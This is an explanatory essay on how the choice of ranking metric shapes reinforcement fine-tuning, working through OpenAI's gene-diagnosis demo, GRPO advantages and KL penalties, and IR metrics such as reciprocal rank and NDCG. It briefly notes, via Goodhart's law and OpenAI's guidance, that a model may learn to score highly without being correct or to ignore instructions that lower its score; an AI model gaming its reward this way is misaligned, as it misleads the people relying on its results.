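# How the choice of metric shapes reinforcement fine-tuning, with ranking metrics as the example

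## How reinforcement fine-tuning turns a score into behaviour

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further by scoring its own outputs. The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, so a single prompt can lead to many different outputs. A program scores a sample of those outputs, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The older method, supervised fine-tuning, needs examples of good answers for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a rule for scoring answers, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on that rule. Ranking tasks show this clearly because there are several standard ways to score a ranked list, and a list that scores well on one can score poorly on another.

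OpenAI demonstrated the method with a ranking task from medicine in its December 2024 broadcast, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Company staff and a computational biologist from Berkeley Lab trained o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of the reasoning model o1, to suggest which gene might be causing a patient's rare disease. The biologist and his colleagues had assembled about 1,100 training cases from published case reports. Each case listed the patient's symptoms and some symptoms the patient did not have, since an absent symptom can rule a gene out. The prompt asked for a list of candidate genes, most likely first, with an explanation. The dataset also included the gene that the case report had identified as the cause, but only the grader, the program that computes the score, had access to it.

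The grader returned 1 if the correct gene came first in the list. In the example on screen, the correct gene, FOXE3, came second and the grader returned 0.7, which The Decoder also reports from OpenAI's slide. The score fell gradually towards zero further down the list, but the presenters gave no formula for this.

Before training, o1-mini put the correct gene first in 17% of about 200 evaluation cases. After training it did so in 31%, compared with 25% for the larger o1. *Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025), an open replication of the task, quotes the same three figures. The 14-point gain is about 28 more cases, which is well outside sampling noise. The 6-point lead over o1 is only about 12 cases and could be due to chance, since a simple comparison of two proportions gives a standard error of about 4.5 points.

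OpenAI showed three measures: the share of cases with the correct gene in first place (called hit@1), the share with it in the first five places, and the share with it anywhere in the list. On the last and most lenient measure, the fine-tuned model reached 45%, according to The Decoder, so more than half of its lists lacked the correct gene. OpenAI had trained the model on a different score, the decaying one, but the fine-tuned model scored highest on all three measures, so the mismatch did no visible harm here.

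The *target* is the behaviour or result the practitioner wants, in this case help towards a correct diagnosis. No program can compute that from a list of gene names, so the team used the position of one recorded gene as a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the target. A *metric*, such as hit@1, is a rule that scores outputs to judge a system. A *reward* is the number an output receives during training, which training pushes up. The same rule often serves as both metric and reward.

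A later study made the gap between the target and the proxy in this example clearer. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers ran another OpenAI model over 376 unsolved cases, after which physicians established 18 diagnoses. The team asked that model to tie symptoms, inheritance, genetic variants and published literature into a justification that a human reviewer could interrogate, "instead of returning only a ranked gene". The 2024 prompt had also asked for an explanation, but the grader, as the presenters described it, only compared the list with the correct gene, so the explanation had no effect on the score.

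### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the developer guide to the service that followed the broadcast, describes a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. With the gene task filled in, one turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. The training program takes a prompt from the dataset, say one patient's case.
2. The policy generates several outputs for that prompt. (*Policy* is the usual name for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.)
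3. The grader gives each output a reward.
4. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the output's reward lies above or below the rewards of the other outputs to the same prompt.
5. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Many versions add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

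OpenAI describes its updates as "policy-gradient" updates without naming the variant. The best-documented variant is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method that most developers had used until then, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. For a group of n outputs with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of output i is

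Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. In the basic version every token of an output receives the same advantage. If the list of genes did well, the update makes the reasoning before it more probable too, along with the explanation and the punctuation.

The groups are fairly large. DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question for *DeepSeekMath*. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 outputs per training step.

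*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing large advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the rewards for those questions have a small spread. With right-or-wrong scoring and a group of 16 outputs, each correct output gets an advantage of 1 if eight are correct, but about 3.9 if it is the only correct one. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model much more than a routine success does.

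Clipping and a KL penalty limit the update. Clipping uses the ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective, which keeps single steps small. The *KL penalty* is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO estimates it from x − log x − 1, where x is the probability of the sampled text under a reference model (usually the starting model) divided by its probability under the policy. The expression is zero when both models give the text the same probability and positive otherwise. GRPO multiplies this estimate by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* sets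 it to 0.001.

### One update under two scores

Suppose the policy produces four lists for the same patient. The correct gene is first in the first list, second in the second, fifth in the third, and missing from the fourth. One practitioner scores the lists by 1/rank (1 divided by the position of the correct gene, or 0 if it is missing), and another scores them by hit@1.

| Position of the correct gene | Reward by 1/rank | Advantage | Reward by hit@1 | Advantage |
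|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | +1.53 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5th | 0.2 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Missing | 0 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under 1/rank, the mean reward is 0.425. The list with the correct gene second scores 0.5, which is above the mean, so the update makes it more probable. Under hit@1, the mean is 0.25 and the same list scores 0, so the update makes it less probable. The patient, the model and the four lists are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of metric.

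OpenAI's grader would also have scored the second list above the mean, by a wider margin than 1/rank does. It gives that list 0.7. The presenters did not give the grader's value for fifth place, but it cannot be above 0.7, so the mean of the four rewards cannot be above 0.6.

The advantage a list gets under 1/rank depends on the other lists in its group. If the other three lists in the group all had the correct gene first, the mean under 1/rank would rise to 0.875, and the second list would get an advantage of −1.73. Both scores give their maximum only to lists with the correct gene first, so a model that could always find the gene would learn to put it first under either score. The choice between them matters for cases the model cannot reliably solve. These were the majority in the OpenAI demonstration, where 69% of lists still did not have the correct gene in first place after training.

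In the bottom two rows, a list with the correct gene in fifth place scores clearly higher by 1/rank than a list without it. Under hit@1 the two lists get equal rewards and hence equal advantages, so the update pushes both down with the same weight, even though a doctor working through the candidates might care a good deal about the difference.

The content of an output enters the update only through its reward. Clipping and the KL penalty also treat outputs differently, but according to how probable they are, not how good they are. If two lists have the correct gene in the same place, they get the same reward, so the update doesn't favour a list with a sound explanation over one with an invented explanation.

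How training affects an unscored property depends on how that property relates to the score. If sound explanations tend to accompany correct lists, training will make sound explanations more common. If the two are unrelated, the quality of the explanations is left to chance. If a property lowers the score, training will make it less common. For example, if longer reasoning found the gene more often, training would teach the model to disregard an instruction to be brief.

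*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek first trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward penalized neither problem. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, so the reward did not create the habit but left it in place. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. This means that there was a small tradeoff between readability and accuracy, and the first reward favoured accuracy because it did not score readability.

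The KL penalty is the only part of the loop that protects unscored properties, and it does so by resisting every kind of change. It may also be weak or absent. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in a 10,400-step run, so the penalty limited drift from a recent policy rather than from the original model. In Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open training library, the default coefficient for GRPO is now zero. The *TRL documentation* explains that several recent studies found the penalty inessential and that omitting it has become common practice.

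*Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, reports that without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end of an attempt, with error rising during training. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no trusted earlier model to stay close to, and the penalty was for distance from the policy that had produced the latest samples. The result is therefore a reason to keep the penalty for stable learning, but it does not show how much the penalty helps preserve a finished model's good habits. With a coefficient of zero, the objective preserves those habits only where the reward happens to depend on them.

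### Metrics and reward models

The gene grader only had to look up a name in a list. Many tasks can't be graded that way, so developers often use a *reward model*, a model trained to predict human or expert judgements, as the grader. Evaluation researchers have built very similar models, which they call metrics, to read a translation or summary and predict how highly a person would rate it.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two groups are doing the same job in separate literatures. Both kinds of system score the quality of generated text, and both are prone to the same faults, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Sometimes the same system is used for both purposes. For example, researchers introduced and tested BLEURT as a text metric, then tried it as a reward model. Yet when Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each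 year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to another made up fewer than 10% of the total. The count is rough because it relied on keywords such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts, but a separate check of where the cited papers had appeared also suggested that the fields seldom cite each other.

Gehrmann ran two small tests of whether the separation has a downside. The first used the hard cases from a reward-model benchmark, in which a model must pick which of two translations human raters preferred. Gehrmann entered CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the preferred one 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, the better of the two large models in the comparison. For English into German, it scored 68%, against 69% for the best model. For translations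 into English, it trailed by 12 points from German and 18 from Chinese. These results are mixed, but the benchmark's creators had not tried any translation metric before concluding from the hard cases that the field needed more sophisticated methods.

The second test had the opposite result. Gehrmann asked general language models to judge whether a summary was faithful to its article, using a large collection of human judgements built for testing metrics. A dedicated metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements, and no general model got above 0.50. The dedicated metric had the advantage of training on data from the same collection, so the result suggests only that an old specialised metric may be a better grader than a new general model where such data exist.

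Gehrmann acknowledges real differences between metrics and reward models. A metric usually covers one narrow aspect of quality, with a definition that different organisations can share. A reward model may have to score nearly everything a chatbot does, including whether it refuses the right requests, which depends on the policies of the company that runs it. Scores from two such reward models are therefore not comparable in the way that two systems' scores on one translation metric are. Metrics also tend to produce continuous scores, while many reward models compare pairs of answers. Reward models matter much less for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, because the grader mostly has to check the model's answer against the known one.

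Gehrmann also advises against merging the fields because a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law). This applies to every ranking score. While hit@1 is only a metric, it is used to evaluate lists that were produced without regard to it. Once it is the reward, training changes the lists to raise hit@1, and the practitioner needs another measure to find out whether they got better. The OpenAI demonstration had other measures, but they all relied on the same recorded gene, so none could have revealed a problem with the explanations.

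### Convenient scores and where to train on them

Doctors want a diagnosis they can check, but the training score uses the position of a single gene in the ranking, mostly because that is easy to compute from existing data. The published case reports already named the gene, so no new labels were needed. Scoring the quality of explanations would have required experts to read them, or a second model to read them and someone to check that model.

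Code for the familiar scores already exists, too. OpenAI's *Graders* lists ready-made options: exact string matching, a range of text-similarity scores that includes BLEU and ROUGE (both of which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer), grading by another language model, and custom Python. Hugging Face's example recipe for GRPO brings in an accuracy reward and a format reward in one line. Papers also report the familiar scores, so a team that trains on accuracy can compare its result with other teams' results. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded correct answers and then reported the share of correct answers on AIME.

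OpenAI's conditions for using its service are sensible, but they too steer users towards the part of a job that has a checkable answer, whether or not that is the part they care about most. The developer guide advises choosing tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, converge on the same answer. The model must already succeed some of the time, since a success rate of 0% leaves nothing to reinforce, and the task should not reward lucky guesses.

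The rest can be scored too, but it takes more work. In one worked example from the same guide, a model is trained to answer questions about a company's security. Half of the reward comes from a string match on the verdict (yes, no or needs review), and the other half comes from a second language model, which rates the explanation against the company's policy. The string match took a few short lines, but for the second model the author had to write out the whole policy, a five-level scale and several graded examples. The author also had to decide how to weight the verdict and the explanation, and chose to count them equally.

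A convenient score can also determine which copy of the model is kept. OpenAI's service saves a copy at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average validation reward. A flaw in the grader therefore affects both training and the selection of copies. OpenAI tells users to inspect the model's behaviour on representative prompts before deployment, because a model may have learned to get high scores without being correct.

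That service is now closing. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations for fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing ones that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner in practice because the only model it supported was o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions. Tessl, a software vendor, links the closure to general models improving enough to reduce the need for fine-tuning.

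Amazon's cloud service Bedrock first offered reinforcement fine-tuning for a single Amazon model, then extended it to models whose weights are public (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Customers can write their own grading code, use a language model as judge, or start from built-in templates for tasks such as mathematics, code and conversation. A walkthrough on the AWS news blog describes the reward function as the place "where I define what constitutes a good response". Anyone who rents a graphics processor can also run the training without a managed service. The open replication of the gene task used Hugging Face's library, and its full training run took about 12 hours and cost about $50.

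## What each ranking metric rewards

Each patient in OpenAI's gene task had one correct answer, but most ranking tasks have several. A search for a drug's side effects, for example, might turn up dozens of useful pages. One list may have a single good item at the top while another has several good items slightly lower down, and which list scores higher depends on which standard metric is used. Most of these metrics come from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. They all rely on *relevance labels*, which are recorded judgements of whether an item is a good answer to a query.

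Suppose a query has ten documents to rank, and three of them are relevant. List A has the relevant documents at positions 1, 9 and 10. List B has them at positions 2, 3 and 4. A reader who needs only one relevant document should prefer List A, because its first document is relevant. A reader who needs all three should prefer List B, because they are in the first four documents and finding them all in List A means going through all ten.

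In the formulas, relᵢ is 1 if the document at position i is relevant and 0 otherwise. R is the total number of relevant documents, here 3. A metric with *cutoff* k counts only the top k positions.

### When one good result is enough

The simplest metric is hit@1, which equals rel₁. List A scores 1 and List B scores 0. The metric suits a reader who sees only the first result, as when a voice assistant reads out a single answer. Because the score depends only on the first result, List B scores the same as a list with no relevant documents, and moving List A's other two relevant documents up to positions 2 and 3 would not raise its score.

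Reciprocal rank is the 1/rank score from the gene example, with the first relevant document in place of the correct gene. List A scores 1/1 = 1 and List B scores 1/2 = 0.5. *Users Versus Models* (Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, 2013) describes the corresponding reader as someone who reads down the list and stops at the first fully relevant document. The score is the share of the documents they read that were fully relevant, which is one of two for List B. Researchers usually report the mean over many queries (MRR), though they dispute whether that average is meaningful. Like hit@1, reciprocal rank gives no credit for a second relevant document.

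### When several results matter

Precision and recall both count the relevant documents in the first k positions:

precision@k = (rel₁ + … + relₖ) / k

recall@k = (rel₁ + … + relₖ) / R

At a cutoff of 5, List A has one relevant document and List B has three, so precision@5 is 1/5 for List A and 3/5 for List B, and recall@5 is 1/3 for List A and 1 for List B. At a cutoff of 10, the two lists tie on both metrics because neither metric depends on the order within the first k positions.

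Precision@k suits a reader who looks at exactly k results, gives each the same attention and dislikes wasted effort. Recall@k suits one who also reads k results but needs a complete set, such as a researcher collecting every trial of a drug. For a single query and cutoff, the two metrics always rank lists the same way, since k and the number of relevant documents are fixed. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over many queries, because recall gives each relevant document more weight if its query has few of them.

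*Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008) argues that recall measures satisfaction poorly, because searchers can't tell what the list has left out. That is right about satisfaction, but searchers may still need documents they don't know are missing. For example, a lawyer who misses a crucial document may lose the case without learning that the document existed.

Average precision depends on both the number of relevant documents and their positions. It takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages the results:

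average precision = (1/R) × the sum of relᵢ × precision@i over all positions i

List A: (1/1 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.507

List B: (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.639

*A new interpretation of average precision* (Robertson, 2008) explains the metric in terms of how people might read a list, although researchers had generally treated it as a measure that didn't model a reader. In this interpretation, each searcher reads down the list and stops at a relevant document, with an equal chance of stopping at any of them. Average precision is the mean of the precision these searchers have experienced when they stop. With List A, a third of them stop after one document, which is relevant. Another third read nine documents to find two relevant ones, and the rest read all ten to find three.

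Moffat and colleagues find this implausible, because a searcher would have to decide whether to stop based on documents further down that they have not seen. Robertson answered an earlier version of the objection by arguing that nobody needs such knowledge. Topics with many relevant documents may be complex ones, on which people need to read more. Robertson accepts, however, that the equal split is naive and that more people probably stop early. If everyone stops at the first relevant document, the same calculation gives reciprocal rank.

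We can also use Robertson's crowd to work out when each list is better. Suppose some of the searchers stop at the first relevant document and the rest divide equally between the second and third. The lists tie when about 47% stop at the first, and List A is better above that share. Average precision corresponds to a share of 33%, so List B scores higher, while reciprocal rank corresponds to 100%, so List A scores higher. A practitioner who knows roughly what share of users want just one good document can therefore use it to choose between the two metrics.

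Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, suits a reader whose attention fades. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed it because a document far down the list is worth less to a reader who may never get that far. They also wanted highly relevant documents to count for more than marginal ones. The usual formula today, for yes-or-no labels, is

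DCG@k = rel₁/log₂ 2 + rel₂/log₂ 3 + … + relₖ/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

where IDCG@k is the DCG@k of the best possible ordering. The first four positions have weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, and positions 9 and 10 have weights of 0.301 and 0.289.

List A: 1 + 0.301 + 0.289 = 1.590

List B: 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 1.562

Best possible (positions 1, 2 and 3): 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131

NDCG@10 is therefore 1.590/2.131 = 0.746 for List A and 1.562/2.131 = 0.733 for List B.

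Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, work out when a score of this kind would correctly predict how much users get from a list. The main conditions are that the chance of viewing a document depends only on its position, that its value does not depend on the other documents, and that the weights equal the real chances of viewing. If the standard weights are read as chances of viewing, they describe a reader with a 63% chance of reaching the second document and a 29% chance of reaching the tenth. This reader's chance of giving up falls from 37% after the first document to 4% after the ninth.

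List A's lead on NDCG@10 depends on that persistence. Its two relevant documents near the bottom add 0.590 to the sum, almost as much as one relevant document in second place would. The margin is only 0.013, so a reader with this pattern of attention has little reason to prefer either list.

| Metric | Reader it suits | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | Looks only at the first result | 1 | 0 |
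| Reciprocal rank | Stops at the first relevant result | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision@5 | Reads five results and dislikes wasted effort | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recall@5 | Reads five results and needs all the relevant ones | 0.333 | 1 |
| Average precision | A crowd, each stopping at a random relevant result | 0.507 | 0.639 |
| NDCG@10 | Reads down the list with fading attention | 0.746 | 0.733 |

The metrics disagree much less when a query has only one relevant item, as in the gene task. Reciprocal rank and average precision are identical, and NDCG is 1/log₂(position + 1). All three put lists in the same order and differ only in how fast the score falls as the relevant item moves down the list. For a correct gene in second place, reciprocal rank gives 0.5 and NDCG gives 0.63, while OpenAI's grader gave 0.7.

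### One name, several formulas

The reward depends on how the metric is coded, because implementations of the same metric can differ. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran ten software libraries on the same set of recommendations. The libraries agreed on precision and recall, but the nine that offered average precision returned five different values for it, from 0.003 to 0.073. Some of the spread came from bugs, but the libraries also differed in whether they divided by R, k, or the smaller of the two. With k = 10, dividing by k would give List A 0.152 and List B 0.192, and a perfect list would score only 0.3.

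Other differences change what the metric rewards. One library's version of reciprocal rank added up 1/position for every relevant document, so it also gave credit for relevant documents after the first. For *UniRank*, a system that reorders mixed text and image results, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a "Recall@k" that is 1 if the first k positions contain at least one relevant item. Under that definition both lists score 1 at a cutoff of 5, although List A has only one of the three relevant documents in its first five positions. It is often unclear from a paper which version of a metric was used. Tamm and colleagues checked 15 papers that introduced recommendation models and could not easily tell in 7 of them.

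### The settings inside NDCG

NDCG has more settings than the other metrics, and several of them can reverse the order of the two lists.

The winner changes twice as the cutoff increases from 1 to 10. List A scores higher at cutoffs of 1 and 2, List B at every cutoff from 3 to 9, and List A again at 10. At a cutoff of 5, List A scores 0.469 and List B scores 0.733. Järvelin and Kekäläinen say that how far down to count depends on how people will use the list and can't be determined from the measure alone.

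Gain is the value of a document before any discount for its position. The choice of gain matters when labels have grades, such as 1 for marginally relevant, 2 for fairly relevant and 3 for highly relevant. Linear gain is the grade itself. Exponential gain is 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns the three grades into 1, 3 and 7. Suppose that in both lists the fairly relevant document comes before the marginally relevant one, and the highly relevant one comes after both. With linear gain, List A scores higher, at 0.665 to List B's 0.641. With exponential gain, List B scores higher, at 0.576 to 0.567, because the highly relevant document counts for more and List A has it in tenth place.

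*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential form with graded labels. Yang and colleagues use it with yes-or-no labels, where it has no effect, since 2¹ − 1 is 1. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also tried values of 1, 10 and 100. They call any such choice "inherently quite arbitrary" and advise trying several. Treating all relevant documents as equal is also a choice, and they consider it harder to justify. In their test data, about half of the relevant documents were only marginally relevant and a fifth were highly relevant.

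The discount has changed since the original paper. Järvelin and Kekäläinen applied no discount at positions numbered below the base of the logarithm, and from there on divided by the logarithm of the position. With base 2, their setting for impatient readers, the first two positions have full weight, and list B wins by 0.810 to 0.614. With base 10, for patient readers, the first ten positions all have full weight, and both lists score a perfect 1. In today's formula, the base can no longer be used to adjust for patience, because changing it multiplies the DCG and the ideal DCG by the same number and leaves the score unchanged.

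A discount can also change which system looks best. Järvelin and Kekäläinen compared five sets of search results on 20 queries, treating all relevant documents as equal. Without a discount, the top two systems scored 0.343 and 0.318. With a discount, they scored 0.331 and 0.335, reversing their order. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the comparison doesn't show which system was better.

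Dividing by the ideal list's DCG never changes the order of two lists for the same query, but it can change the order of two systems over several queries. For example, one query might have a single relevant document and another might have three. System X puts the single document first but produces List B for the other query. System Y puts the single document second and ranks the other query perfectly. Y has the higher mean DCG (1.381 against 1.281), but X has the higher mean NDCG (0.866 against 0.815). NDCG counts both queries equally, whereas DCG gives more weight to the query with more relevant documents. Jeunen and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible and also give empirical evidence of them.

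The score also depends on which documents go into the ideal list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen use every document known to be relevant to the query, while the UniRank formula uses only the candidates that the system received for reordering. If an earlier search stage had missed a fourth relevant document, the original method would cut List A's score from 0.746 to 0.621, but the UniRank method would leave it at 0.746. The UniRank method seems fair for a system that can only reorder what it receives. It would be a bad reward for a language model that writes its own list if the code built the ideal list from the items the model included, because a list containing only one relevant document would score a perfect 1.

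Finally, some queries have no relevant item, so their ideal DCG is zero and NDCG would require dividing by zero. Yang and colleagues set NDCG to 0 for these queries. Other options are to skip them or set their NDCG to 1. If a tenth of the queries are like this and a system averages 0.80 on the rest, its overall score is 0.72, 0.80 or 0.82 depending on the rule. The rule does not affect which of two systems scores higher on the same queries, because every list gets the same score on a query with no relevant item. For the same reason, none of the three rules rewards a system for returning an empty list on such a query.

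### Do people prefer the higher-scoring list?

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, measured how often people preferred the list of search results with the higher score. They showed 296 paid online workers pairs of top-ten lists side by side, taken from 19 search systems on 30 topics, along with a description of what the searcher wanted. To catch careless answers, they included some pairs in which one list belonged to a different topic, and they discarded everything from another 46 workers who chose the off-topic list.

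Reciprocal rank agreed with the workers on 67% of pairs, NDCG on 65% and precision@10 on 62%, and the differences were not statistically significant. In about half of the pairs, one list had no relevant document, and every metric agreed with the workers 72% of the time. The other half is a better test because both lists had a relevant document and the metrics could differ. In those pairs, agreement fell to 62% for reciprocal rank, 58% for NDCG and 49% for precision@10. Workers could also call a pair equal, and they preferred the list that precision@10 scored lower in 42% of cases.

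Reciprocal rank's small lead over NDCG is weak evidence, because these percentages leave out pairs in which the metric gave both lists the same score, and reciprocal rank had more of those. With them included, NDCG agreed in 56% of pairs and reciprocal rank in 55%. The weak result for precision@10 looks more reliable, but the researchers chose lists with equal numbers of relevant documents for the topic as a whole, which probably disadvantaged precision@10 because it only counts relevant documents. The labels were also yes-or-no, so the study could not test graded gain.

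The workers' comments help explain why no metric did better. The researchers sorted 1,307 comments by the reason given. Workers mentioned the position of the good results in only 69 comments and the number of good results in 123, but in 265 they mentioned a specific link they wanted or were glad to see, such as a Wikipedia page. In others, they complained about advertising, duplicates or dead links. A formula based only on positions and relevance labels can't account for most of these reasons. Sanderson and colleagues add that preferring a list is not the same as being satisfied with it or completing a task with it.

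In *Predicting User Preferences*, Sirotkin (2011) found that DCG predicted people's preferences better than average precision or plain precision did. Counting more results sometimes made the predictions worse, so a larger cutoff is not necessarily safer.

Moffat and colleagues tested the imagined readers more directly, by tracking the eye movements of 34 students and staff at an Australian university during search tasks. On average, people looked at higher results earlier, but they often skipped ahead or went back. They were especially likely to stop at position 7, where the screen ended, and at position 10, where the page ended. The average chance of looking at another result was about 75% at almost every position, whereas the reader implied by NDCG becomes steadily more likely to continue. Each person's starting chance of continuing varied from 57% to 99%.

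Whether people continued down the list depended more on what they had already found than on how far down they were. Once they had found as many useful documents as they had expected to need, their odds of continuing were about a third of what they had been at the start. The researchers compared several statistical models of these decisions. One allowed a different chance of continuing at each position, so it covered every possible fixed discount, including the logarithmic one. After a penalty for its extra parameters, it did worse than a model with one constant chance. A model based on whether the current document was relevant, similar to reciprocal rank, did somewhat better than both. All three did much worse than a model that included the individual person and their progress towards the number of documents they expected to need. The study could not test average precision, because that would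 have required labels for documents that nobody opened.

DCG looks better in live use. Jeunen and colleagues at the social media company ShareChat compared offline scores with what users did on a large recommendation platform. DCG, calculated under their conditions, rose and fell with user activity over time, but NDCG did not. In direct comparisons between two versions of the system, both metrics pointed in the right direction, but DCG was better at detecting real improvements. Each item filled most of a phone screen, so the company could tell fairly accurately which items people had seen and estimate the discount from that. This is much harder with a page of search results, which shows several items at once.

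## When two metrics call for different behaviour

Two metrics can differ on which of two lists is better and still train the same model, as long as the best list the model could write is the same under both. This happens when a query has exactly one correct answer and the model assigns a fixed probability to each candidate.

Suppose a model gives three genes a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of causing a patient's disease. A metric pays w₁ if the correct gene is in first place, w₂ if it is in second place and so on, and never pays more for a lower place. If pᵢ is the probability of the gene in position i, the expected score of a list is

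w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Now take any list in which a less probable gene, at position i, stands above a more probable one, at position j. Swapping them changes the expected score by

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(pⱼ − pᵢ)

Neither factor is negative, so the swap never lowers the expected score. Repeating such swaps ends with the genes sorted by probability, so no other order has a higher expected score. For example, reciprocal rank gives the order 30%, 50%, 20% an expected score of 0.617, and swapping the first two raises it to 0.717. The same argument applies to hit@1, recall@k, NDCG and OpenAI's gene score. Under some of these metrics, several orders tie for the best expected score, but the sorted order is always among them.

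Researchers call this rule the probability ranking principle. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that it holds only under certain assumptions. The main difficulty he found is that the principle treats each document independently of the rest.

The argument also requires a table of probabilities to sort, which a language model that writes out a list does not have. Reinforcement fine-tuning makes whole lists more or less probable, so it can change which items the model lists as well as their order.

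### Safe lists and risky ones

Suppose method X puts the correct answer first half the time and leaves it out otherwise, while method Y always puts it third. X scores higher on reciprocal rank, 0.5 to 0.33, but Y scores higher on recall@5, 1 to 0.5. Both score 0.5 on NDCG, which gives third place a weight of one half.

All three metrics score first place at least as high as third, and third higher than a missing answer. They reward different behaviour because training maximises the average score, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Each metric therefore determines what chance of first place is worth as much as a guaranteed lower place. The table shows these chances, assuming the answer is otherwise missing.

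| Certain place | Hit@1 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG@10 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0% | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 3rd | 0% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 5th | 0% | 20% | 39% | 100% |
| 10th | 0% | 10% | 29% | 0% |

OpenAI's gene grader gave a score of 0.7 when the correct gene was ranked second, so under that score a model should give up a guaranteed second place only for a more than 70% chance of first. That seems reasonable for a doctor who will look at several genes, but it would be too cautious for a program that acts only on the first.

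Method Y is artificial, since anyone who knew its pattern would move the third item to the top. A milder version of the choice might arise with a real model, which could base the whole list on one line of reasoning or spread it over several.

Multiplying every reward by ten or adding a constant changes neither the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards nor GRPO's advantages. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps can change which behaviour scores higher. For example, the square root of reciprocal rank puts individual lists in the same order as reciprocal rank, but it gives third place 0.577 instead of 0.333, so Y has a higher average reward than X.

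Graded labels raise a similar problem. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) distinguished ranking by degree of relevance from ranking by probability of relevance, and concluded that neither was adequate alone and that no single principle could replace the two. A reward has to combine them, and in DCG the gain setting determines how. Suppose one document is certain to be marginally relevant (grade 1), while another has a 30% chance of being highly relevant (grade 3) and is otherwise useless. With linear gain, their expected values are 1 and 0.9, so the certain document should go first, but with exponential gain they are 1 and 2.1, which reverses the order.

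### Variety or repetition

When a query has several relevant documents, the best order for the same candidates with the same probabilities can depend on the metric. Precision@k and DCG add a fixed amount for each relevant document, whatever else is in the list, so the swap argument still works for them. Under reciprocal rank, a document's value depends on whether any document above it is relevant.

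*Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) uses the query "Trojan horse", which could refer to malware or to the Greek myth. Suppose 70% of the people who type it mean malware and 30% mean the myth, any page on the intended meaning is relevant, and there is room for two pages. Two malware pages have an expected precision of 0.7, while one page on each meaning has 0.5. If the mixed list puts the malware page first, its expected reciprocal rank is 0.85, compared with 0.7 for the malware list. The mixed list gives everyone a relevant page, while the malware list gives 30% of people none. Rewarding every relevant page therefore favours repeating the most likely meaning, while rewarding only the first one favours variety.

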